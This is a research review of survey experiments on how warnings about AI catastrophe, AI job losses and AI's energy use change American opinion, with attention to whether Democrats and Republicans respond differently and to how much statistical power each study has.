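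NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* summarises two large experiments suggesting that people rely less on party cues when they know more about a policy. Few voters know much about proposals to regulate advanced AI, so they may rely more on party cues when judging them. If the finding applies here, a warning that explains what a proposed law would do may both persuade readers and make them less reliant on later party cues.

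### When the messenger belongs to the other party

In the experiments on leaders' positions, someone disagreed with the message. A different problem arises when readers think the message itself comes from the other side.

Like AI, solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it) is an unfamiliar technology on which the parties have only partly taken sides. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes an experiment in which people heard about it from a messenger who belonged to either their own party or the other one, and rated their support on a scale from 0 to 10.

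| | Republican messenger | Democratic messenger |
|---|---|---|
| Support among Republicans | 3.85 | 3.48 |
| Support among Democrats | 5.54 | 5.95 |
| Party gap | 1.69 | 2.47 |

The messenger's party shifted support by about 0.4 points among both Democrats and Republicans, and shifted trust in the messenger by more than a point. A Republican messenger brings the parties closer together by raising support among Republicans and lowering it among Democrats. A campaign that recruits Republicans to warn about AI should expect to lose some support among Democrats, although Democrats are already more worried and may need less persuading.

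*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) comes closer to AI, but it is about trust in a source, not AI risk. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot's task was to change their minds. Beforehand, some saw a message saying that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Trump, and Republicans with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House.

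Without any such message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest version of the message, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. The loss of persuasion was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant.

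People who had seen the strongest version also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, which DiGiuseppe and Robison take as a sign of motivated reasoning. They may be right, but someone with no stake in the answer might also question a source more closely after learning that it was slanted. Nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained.

Taken with Tappin and colleagues' result, this suggests that Republicans would discount a warning about AI more if they thought it came from Democrats than if they merely knew that Trump disagreed with it. The comparison is loose, because one experiment used conversations about economics and the other used short texts on 24 issues. A company head also has no fixed partisan meaning, since photographs of the same man served as a cue against either party. Conservatives may also distrust warnings from AI companies for reasons unrelated to party.

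In experiments on fracking and carbon nanotubes, Bolsen and Druckman found in 2015 that politicized claims about the science lowered support for the technology. Corrections and advance warnings about such claims raised support again.

None of the experiments described here attached a party, a politician or an industry figure to an argument about AI catastrophe or a proposal to regulate AI. Any prediction about how Trump's opposition would change the effect of an AI warning is therefore an extrapolation from research on waterboarding, health care and vaccines. Language models can't substitute for human respondents in testing this. Pate and colleagues gave ten models the materials from four experiments on motivated reasoning, including the 2013 experiment, and the models' answers did not follow the human pattern.

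To fill the gap, researchers could vary the warning and the cue separately, as Tappin and colleagues did, but they would need a large sample. Suppose a warning raises concern by 4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, and Trump's opposition eliminates that effect among Republicans. Researchers would need about 4,900 Republicans to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and four times as many if his opposition only halved the effect. Asking participants about AI beforehand could reduce the 4,900 to about 1,800, if their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8.

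## Experiments with warnings of AI catastrophe

Several researchers have shown Americans a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe and measured how their opinions changed. They report the average change but not the change within each party. The averages still limit how differently the two parties could have responded, and researchers could reanalyse some of the data by party.

If a sample is split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in a warning's effect on the two parties when that difference is about 5.6 times the standard error of the average effect. If the warning doesn't backfire with either party, the difference can be at most twice the average effect, which happens when the warning persuades one party and has no effect on the other. So unless the average effect is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, an experiment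 could easily miss even a difference that large.

### Headlines about extinction

The largest test consists of three experiments from 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research.

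Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines. Depending on the group, all five were about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A comparison group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed people's answers, compared with reading nothing. "Significant" means statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

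| Question | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing existential harm? | February, 3,000 Americans | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 4,800 Americans | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| Is AI capable of causing immediate harm? | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
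| How large would the impact of immediate harm be? | May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
| How likely is immediate harm within ten years? | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

Five short headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, with no consistent sign that this distracted them from more immediate problems. The size of the effect depends on how researchers ask the question. The headlines shifted answers by 6% or 7% of the range on the five-point scale and by about 3% on the ten-point scale.

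The capability question was also ambiguous because it asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone could think AI capable of wiping out humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. People in the June experiment rated existential risks as much less likely than immediate ones.

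Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, so the data should include plenty of conservatives. Their article gives no results by ideology or party, but they have put the data and code in a public archive. If the files include the ideology information used to balance the samples, anyone could calculate the headlines' effect on liberals and conservatives separately, using ideology as a fair substitute for party.

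The ten-point scale wouldn't be much use for comparing the parties. The effect of 0.31 has a p-value of 0.04 before correction, which implies a standard error of about 0.15. A party difference would have to be about 0.84 points to be reliably detectable, but the largest possible without backlash is 0.62. The five-point scale is more promising because the other p-values suggest a standard error of 0.05 or 0.06, so the June experiment could reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.3 points. If Democrats moved 0.40 points and Republicans 0.10, the experiment would probably show the difference, but it probably wouldn't if Democrats moved 0.30 and Republicans 0.20.

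### Longer texts, and the step from fear to policy

Another large experiment, run in May 2024, used full-length articles instead of headlines. Three researchers surveyed an online panel that matched the US population on age, gender, education, race and region. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, another read one of similar length on its risks, and a comparison group read only the definition.

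The article on risks covered the same subjects as the one on benefits: jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. It warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write. It did not warn of an AI catastrophe, so the experiment is included here only as the closest comparison. The experiment does show how a detailed negative article can affect opinion on policy.

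| Question (1 to 7) | Effect of the benefits article | Effect of the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care and so on | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No clear effect | +0.31 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | No clear effect | −0.22 |

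(The researchers also asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. They report the same two effects and the same p-values for that question as for support for development, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

The article on risks changed readers' expectations about AI almost four times as much as it changed their views on regulation. Some readers may have already wanted regulation. Others may have come to dislike AI without thinking the federal government would handle it well.

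The researchers did not report effects by party, and suggested that others study how responses vary between groups of people. Their experiment would have had difficulty detecting a party difference on regulation. The effect of 0.21 has a p-value of 0.008, so its standard error is about 0.08. If one party had moved 0.42 points and the other not at all, the experiment would have missed the difference about one time in four. A party difference in support for AI development could be easier to detect, because the average effect there was three times as large.

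Another weakness of the design is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article. The comparison group had no article to read, so no one in it could be removed for this reason. The final sample had 1,330 people in the comparison group but only 877 in the group that read about risks. If impatient people care less about AI, the two groups were no longer alike on average. If Republicans were quicker than Democrats to skip an article criticising AI, or the reverse, the removals would also distort the difference in effects between the parties.

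The length of the article probably explains part of the size of these effects. In a 2021 study, Bingaman and colleagues showed people a single sentence that, unlike the article, mentioned extinction. It said that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who saw the sentence and 58% among people who saw no message.

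The best test of a full-length catastrophe argument is in Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. In the experiment, 1,200 Americans either read one of three articles or were in a comparison group. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe because people misuse them or lose control of them. One article focused only on the danger, one emphasised promising work to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

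The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers gave the highest answer, compared with 2% of the comparison group, and the share who gave the lowest answer was two-thirds lower among its readers. It also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI, roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article raised support for the agency the most, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance.

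Roniger thinks the hopeful article did well because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. That is plausible, but Roniger randomly assigned only the articles, not those beliefs, so people who already favoured regulation may have been readier to say that it works. Roniger also wrote only one article of each kind, so something other than the emotional tone could explain the differences. The paper itself warns that the analysis tested too many things.

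In the only remark about party, a reply to a comment on the study, Roniger wrote that Republicans "hold higher risk perceptions already but are less supportive of AI regulation". This compares the parties' views, not the effects of the warnings on each party. The polls of autumn 2026 found the reverse about concern, with Democrats more worried on every question. This may be because the study's survey took place before Trump returned to office, and people may trust the government with AI more when their own party runs it. A difference in who took part could also explain the reversal.

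The remark suggests that Roniger recorded participants' party. If so, the effects by party can be calculated from the data, which Roniger has offered to share. The estimates would be imprecise because each group had only about 300 people.

If Republicans already saw the danger but doubted the remedy, another frightening article would have done little to win their support for regulation. They might have responded better to the hopeful article, which argued that something could be done. Nobody seems to have tested this. An easy test would be to show both articles to enough people from both parties and ask about risk and regulation separately.

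### When the argument hardly matters

A much rougher poll raises the question of whether arguments about AI risk persuade anyone. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling in 2024 by AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read a short argument, rated it, and then estimated the probability again.

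The pollsters used ten arguments that AI is dangerous, for example that people might lose out to a more capable "second species", or that AI could speed up events until nobody can manage them. An eleventh text served as a control. They introduced it in the same words, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music.

On average, the ten real arguments raised participants' probability estimates by about 1.3 percentage points. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. If those percentages represent 100 people raising their estimate and 75 lowering it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Participants rated the argument about music the third most compelling of the eleven, and two of the real arguments did less to raise estimates.

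This result is weaker evidence against persuading the public with reasons than it seems, because only about 45 people read each text. All eleven average ratings were between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.35, so the ranking is mostly noise. The participants may also have read carelessly. One rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

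Two of the poll's odder results matter more for comparing Democrats with Republicans.

In the first round, the pollsters printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it, which is very unlikely to be chance. Without the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. Outside a survey, Republicans might usually hear a warning followed by a reply about China, while Democrats usually hear it alone. Their estimates could then move in opposite directions even if both parties respond alike to the same arguments.

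The argument from expert opinion did worst. It told people that experts put a substantial probability on human extinction, and gave 5% as an example. Before reading anything, participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A reader of the post suggested that people moved towards the 5% figure, which for most of them meant lowering their estimates.

If that is right, a message like this could produce what looks like partisan backlash. Suppose a typical Democrat starts with an estimate of 15% and a typical Republican with 3%, and both move halfway to any figure that experts give. After reading "5%", the Democrat goes down to 10% and the Republican up to 4%. The parties move in opposite directions even though both give the experts the same weight. Coppock could reply that a number in the middle of the range isn't an argument for one side, so his hypothesis doesn't cover it. But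 campaigners do quote such numbers as warnings, and a researcher who tests one should check each party's initial estimate.

People changed their answers up or down more often with a slider than with a text box or buttons, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. They also gave lower probabilities with buttons, which included options for "under 1%" and "1–5%".

AI Impacts gives no results by party. The individual responses are public, but even if they identified everyone's party, splitting 45 people would leave about 22 in each group, too few to help much.

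### Before-and-after studies

The remaining studies have no untreated comparison group, so they can't show how much change the message caused. Some still contain useful clues.

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him for another 35, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

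About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similar if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

The respondents differed from typical Americans. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about it, and half the audience is missing from the results. Respondents may also have felt they were expected to give a higher answer at the end. The survey had no question about party, and an audience drawn largely from Harvard staff and a bookshop's mailing list probably included few Republicans.

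The most interesting result concerns how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

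The groups are small, and the fall among experts comes from two people. But people with more prior familiarity did not start with higher estimates, so their results aren't explained just by starting closer to the top of the scale. The pattern fits Kahan's point that people who don't change their minds may have already heard the arguments.

A difference in how familiar people already are with AI risk could easily be mistaken for a partisan difference. If Democrats have read more about the dangers of AI than Republicans have, the same talk would move Republicans further, even without motivated reasoning on either side. Researchers comparing the parties should therefore ask people what they have already heard before showing them the message. Kestin and Soares asked afterwards, when an hour of discussion might have changed how expert people felt.

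Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, took a different approach and asked people to report their own change. Twenty friends and relatives and 80 people from Prolific each read one of four texts:

- a summary of experts' concerns
- an explanation of how AI might pursue its goals too literally
- an analogy between humans overseeing a superintelligence and an eight-year-old in charge of a company
- a story about gradually losing control of AI

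This took about three minutes on average, including the questions. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

These figures are hard to trust because three of the five possible answers reported more concern (slightly, moderately or much more). The other two were less concern and no change. Someone who picked an answer at random would therefore have reported more concern 60% of the time. Another defect is that the question relied on people to report how their own views had changed, as the 1979 death penalty study did.

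Short arguments about AI risk raised the estimates of 20% of people in the AI Impacts poll, which asked for a probability twice, while 79% of people said they were more concerned when Wilson asked them directly. The texts and questions were different, but one set of arguments is unlikely to have been four times as persuasive, so most of the gap probably comes from how the studies measured persuasion. Expert opinion did worst in the poll but came second among the four texts for raising concern in Wilson's pilot, behind the story about losing control. The differences between those four texts were not statistically significant.

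Self-reported change would be especially misleading in a comparison of the parties. If worry about AI became associated with Democrats, they would have a reason to say that a warning had alarmed them, and Republicans would have a reason to say that it hadn't, whether or not their opinions had changed. Wilson did not ask participants about their party.

Earlier before-and-after studies have the advantage of measuring concern directly. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale after people saw an item from *The Economist*. But people who rate their concern just before and after seeing an alarming article can easily guess what the researcher expects. *Paper summary* describes a similar study of Americans and Dutch people, which broke down its results by age, gender, education, country and field of work, but not by party.

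### Are the 2024 results out of date?

The main experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, and Americans have probably heard many more warnings about AI since. If familiarity makes people harder to persuade, as the Harvard results suggest, the same headlines would probably have less effect now. Democrats and Republicans may also have become familiar with the subject at different speeds.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) offers a better test of the role of familiarity, though neither of its two experiments dealt with AI risk. It describes a system in which people write a story about their own lives under an imagined policy while a language model suggests the next few words. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a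 cyberattack on satellites.

Writing a personal story raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and support for protecting satellites by 0.54, compared with reading a story by an expert. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising, but they also asked different questions in the two experiments, so polarisation may not be the explanation. On science funding, the effect was 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject and close to zero among the rest. Because the researchers asked about familiarity in a randomised experiment, the pattern at Harvard is less likely to be peculiar to one audience.

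Ashkinaze and colleagues set party quotas when recruiting for the science funding experiment. A version about losing control of AI could also use party quotas. A story about the participant's own town and job might reach people who find extinction too abstract to think about.

Other recent work has tested messages without measuring the treatment effect on each party. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is based on focus groups, which can show how people react to a message but not how much it changes opinion across a whole party.

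### How large a party difference could have gone unnoticed?

The last column of the next table gives the smallest difference, in standard deviations, between the parties' effects that each study would detect 80% of the time. These are best-case figures because they assume that the researchers recorded party, that everyone belongs to one of two equally large parties (independents would make every figure larger), and that participants were spread evenly across the experimental groups where the exact numbers aren't available.

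| Study | People compared | Can it speak to the party comparison? | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, February 2024 | About 750 and 750 | Perhaps, through ideology | 0.29 |
| Hoes and Gilardi, May 2024, Americans only | About 375 and 375 | Perhaps, through ideology | 0.41 |
| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | About 1,200 and 1,200 | Perhaps, through ideology | 0.23 |
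| Mock article on AI's risks, May 2024 | 877 and 1,330 | Only for everyday risks, and only if party is in the data | 0.24 |
| Roniger, frightening article | About 300 and 300 | Probably, since Roniger compared the parties' opinions | 0.46 |
| AI Impacts, ten arguments against the one about music | About 455 and 45 | Only if party is in the data | 0.87 |
| Kestin and Soares | 89, no comparison group | No | None |
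| Wilson | 100, no untreated group | No | None |

The AI Impacts figure would improve to about 0.5 after adjusting for people's first answers, if those correlate at 0.8 with their second.

Coppock's typical effect is a tenth of a standard deviation, so if only one party moved, the parties' responses would differ by 0.2 standard deviations. That is the largest difference possible without backlash, and none of these experiments would reliably detect it. But the warnings about AI seem to have had larger effects than the typical message. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of between 1 and 1.2, the existential-risk headlines moved people by between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. If only one party had moved, the difference would have been at least 0.4, which would probably have shown up in the February and June experiments if anyone had tested for it.

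Combining those two experiments would give the best comparison now available. The combined data could reliably detect a difference of 0.18 standard deviations between the parties' responses. If the true difference were zero, they would also have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 0.19. But with an average effect of about 0.23, passing that test would not rule out that one party moved more than twice as far as the other.

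## Experiments with information on AI's effect on jobs and the environment

Researchers have also tested messages about job losses and the energy that AI consumes, which are more familiar worries than AI catastrophe. Democrats and Republicans have argued for decades about how to protect workers and the environment, so if partisan motivated reasoning affects how people respond to messages about AI, it should be easier to find in these experiments.

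### A politician's speech about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy, including 3,979 Americans. The experiment ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, just before the US presidential election. Some participants read a short speech by an invented politician, and a comparison group read nothing.

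The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, with AI's benefits concentrated "in the hands of tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The optimistic speech predicted new jobs and more creative work, and promised not to let "misplaced fears" stop the technology. A balanced speech combined the two, and none of the three named a party.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave two arguments for their answer. In the comparison group, 64% wanted intervention. The table shows how much each speech changed the answers, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets for the American sample.

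| Answer | Speech | All three countries | United States only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 (2.1) |
| | Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8 (2.1) |
| | Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 (2.1) |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | Optimistic | −2.9 | −3.3 (2.0) |
| | Balanced | +5.5 | +7.3 (2.0) |
| | Pessimistic | +12.1 | +11.5 (2.0) |

Unlike the comparison group, participants who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Some dropped out at that point, and those who stayed were slightly better educated and better off than the comparison group. When Battiston and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for this, the effects became slightly larger, so dropout probably doesn't explain the effects.

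The speeches had a less consistent effect on support for particular policies. Participants could choose as many as they liked from a list of nine, including a minimum wage, a universal income and stronger regulation of AI. People who had read any of the speeches, even the optimistic one, chose regulation, redistribution and education somewhat more often than people who had read nothing, perhaps only because reading about the subject made them choose more policies overall. Comparing the speeches with each other tests the arguments better, and the pessimistic speech produced clearly more support than the optimistic one for taxing firms that use robots.

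The pessimistic speech didn't make people more willing to sign a petition about AI, and the optimistic and balanced speeches made them about 3 points less willing. Battiston and colleagues conclude that political talk about AI reduces polarization, but they measure polarization by how many people choose the petitions at the two extremes, not by the gap between the parties. Even on their measure, the pessimistic speech increased polarization very slightly.

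### How much the ideology result leaves open

Battiston and colleagues asked participants to place themselves on a left-right scale and found no significant difference in the speeches' effects by ideology. That fits parallel persuasion, but the comparison combines all three countries, with no separate estimates for left-wing and right-wing Americans.

The American averages give a rough idea of how precise a party comparison would be. About 44% of the American sample planned to vote Democratic and 37% Republican. If the standard error of the pessimistic speech's effect is 2.1 points for the whole sample, it should be about 3.2 among Democrats, 3.4 among Republicans and 4.7 for the difference between them. An estimated difference of zero would then have a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +9 points. The speech could have raised demand for intervention by 10 points among Democrats and 2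 among Republicans without the study detecting a difference. Even if the speech had moved only Democrats, the study would have missed the difference about three times in ten.

Combining the three countries makes the estimates more precise. But if the left, centre and right each made up a third of the sample, the interval for the difference between left and right would still extend about 6 points either side of the estimate, almost as much as the speech's average effect. So one side could have moved more than twice as far as the other. Battiston and colleagues recorded how Americans planned to vote, so they could calculate the effects by party.

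The pessimistic speech might also have contained a party cue, since a promise to defend workers against tycoons could sound Democratic to an American. The survey provides some evidence against this. When Battiston and colleagues asked participants whether it seemed politically slanted, 84% said no. The rest were evenly split between seeing a left-wing and a right-wing slant, and the answers didn't depend on which speech people had read.

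### Larger movement among people who disagreed

Before showing participants a speech, Battiston and colleagues asked them to write how they thought automation and AI would affect jobs. They used a language model to sort the answers, of which 37% were pessimistic, 23% balanced and 11% optimistic. Most of the rest were from people who didn't know.

The speeches mainly moved people who had initially disagreed with them. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. Optimists accounted for most of the increase in people mentioning job losses after the pessimistic and balanced speeches. If people had been defending their existing beliefs, the opposite should have happened.

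Many pessimists would have mentioned job losses anyway, which left less room for a speech to change their answers, so this difference doesn't mean that people who disagree with a speech are more open-minded than people who agree with it. If each party contains a similar mix of pessimists and optimists, a difference like this will hardly show up in a comparison of the parties.

The result for optimists is also less certain than the study's size suggests. Only about 300 optimists read the pessimistic speech, so the margin of error on its effect among them is roughly 7 points.

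Other experiments on AI and work show a similar pattern. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed two-minute videos to about 2,000 American and British managers in November 2025. Over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, and only 13% expected it mainly to replace workers. A video on job displacement reduced their willingness to adopt or promote AI at work by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect. A video on productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because most of the managers already believed its message.

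*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) reports an earlier experiment in the United States and Germany, in which telling people about research on the likely effects of automation made them less worried about it. Their responses depended on their prior beliefs about the future. A campaigner planning a warning about AI may therefore learn more from people's existing expectations than from how they vote.

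### Two months later

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025. By then, people who had read different speeches no longer differed significantly in whether they wanted politicians to intervene (p = 0.80) or in their support for any specific policy. In Coppock's experiments, by comparison, a third to a half of the effect remained after ten days.

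The follow-up included only about a quarter of the original participants. It would very probably have detected effects of the original size, but it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting effects half that size. Some of the change in opinion may therefore have lasted undetected.

The speeches contained hardly any facts, and Battiston and colleagues suggest that they brought the issue to mind without teaching people much. That kind of effect usually fades quickly. Events between the two surveys, including Trump's election and the collapse of the German government, may also have changed what people wanted from politicians.

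### Telling people when it will happen

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults to test whether people worry more about AI taking jobs if they expect it sooner. Most read that experts expected "transformative AI" to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. One group read that it would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and a third in 2060. A comparison group received no date.

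UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) gives the main results, which Menon and Zhang published in the *Journal of Politics*. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more concerned about losing jobs to technology, but didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Forecasting an earlier date generally didn't change concern or policy support.

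UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, taken individually, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable. That could be right, but a significant effect for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 don't show that the two forecasts had different effects.

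Neither of these accounts gives results by party. The experiment found no average effect on policy views, but the forecasts could have made Democrats more favourable to a basic income and Republicans less so. I know of no evidence that this happened. If the four groups were the same size and participants were split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations between the parties' responses to the forecasts. It would have a little under a 60% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which Coppock considers typical, so the forecasts may have changed policy views slightly without the experiment detecting it.

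Zhang had already found the same gap between worry and support for policy. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) describes three earlier experiments in which making people more aware of automation at work didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

In the later experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic message did increase demand for government action, probably partly because the speech included an explicit promise to protect workers, while Menon and Zhang presented only forecasts. The questions also differed. Someone can agree that "politicians should intervene" while disliking every policy they might adopt. A basic income is a more specific policy, and many people had an opinion about it before they had thought much about AI.

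### AI's energy use

The environment is a more obviously partisan subject. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans in 2025. One group read a negative message, that using AI for every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland. Another read a positive message, that AI could reduce energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more in combination with other measures. Half of each group saw the message attributed to a scientific source and half to a news article. A comparison group read neither message.

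Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the average in the comparison group and the effect of each message, with standard errors in brackets.

| Question | Comparison group | Negative message | Positive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | −29.4 (3.3) | +20.5 (3.1) |
| AI will be good for humanity | 32.8 | −10.5 (3.3) | +1.8 (3.2) |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | 41.7 | +5.4 (2.8) | −4.2 (2.9) |
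| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | −6.3 (2.9) | +15.4 (2.9) |

The negative message changed beliefs about the environment by about half a standard deviation, but support for regulation by only about a tenth. The effect on regulation is significant in the one-sided test that Brodeur and colleagues had planned, but narrowly misses significance in a two-sided test. The positive message had a large effect on support for subsidies, probably because the subsidies were for the kind of technology it praised. As with the speeches about jobs, people's policy views changed most when the message was closely related to the policy.

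Brodeur and colleagues found that attributing a message to a scientist or to the news affected only one of the many answers they compared, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. This result is an average across respondents, so if Democrats trusted the scientist more and Republicans trusted the scientist less, the two effects could have cancelled out.

Brodeur and colleagues report no results by party or ideology. They say they collected data on political ideology, but their list of survey questions doesn't include it. They asked about trust in scientists and in the news, and planned to compare the effects on people with different levels of trust, but left this for future work. That comparison would be worth making because, if the scientific version had less effect on people who distrust scientists, a similar difference between the parties could arise without partisan motivated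 reasoning.

If someone could add participants' party to the data, the question about the environment would be far more useful than the one about regulation. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the experiment could reliably detect a party difference of about 18 points in the negative message's effect on environmental beliefs, for example if Democrats had moved 38 points and Republicans 20. For regulation, the difference would have to be about 16 points, but it could not exceed about 11 unless one party had moved against the message.

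### From jobs to catastrophe

Polls suggest that the parties are further apart on jobs and the environment than on AI's threat to humanity. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing work to AI. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that concern about AI's environmental impact was 13 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, although the gap was wider for every other industry in the poll. In the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI would threaten the future of humanity. The polls asked different questions, and the gap on whether the risks are "very serious" was 24 points in September 2026, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

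If partisans have less to defend on extinction than on jobs, finding that both parties respond alike to warnings about jobs would suggest that they also respond alike to warnings about extinction. But if Republicans responded less than Democrats to a warning about jobs, they could still respond as much to one about extinction, because they might only be resisting the minimum wage or unemployment benefits that they expect to follow from the jobs warning.

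If Republicans trusted AI researchers much less than Democrats did, the parties could respond alike to warnings about jobs but differently to warnings about human extinction. Most people know someone who has lost a job and can judge claims about work partly from experience, but they have to rely more on experts for claims about extinction. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence against such a gap in trust. In surveys between 2023 and 2025, political ideology predicted people's views of climate science much better than their views of AI science.

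The experiments on jobs had weak effects on policy views, but warnings about catastrophe may have stronger ones. People have argued about retraining and the minimum wage for decades, but few have a firm view on safety tests for AI models or a pause in development. Roniger's articles about catastrophe raised support for a pause and for a new regulator.

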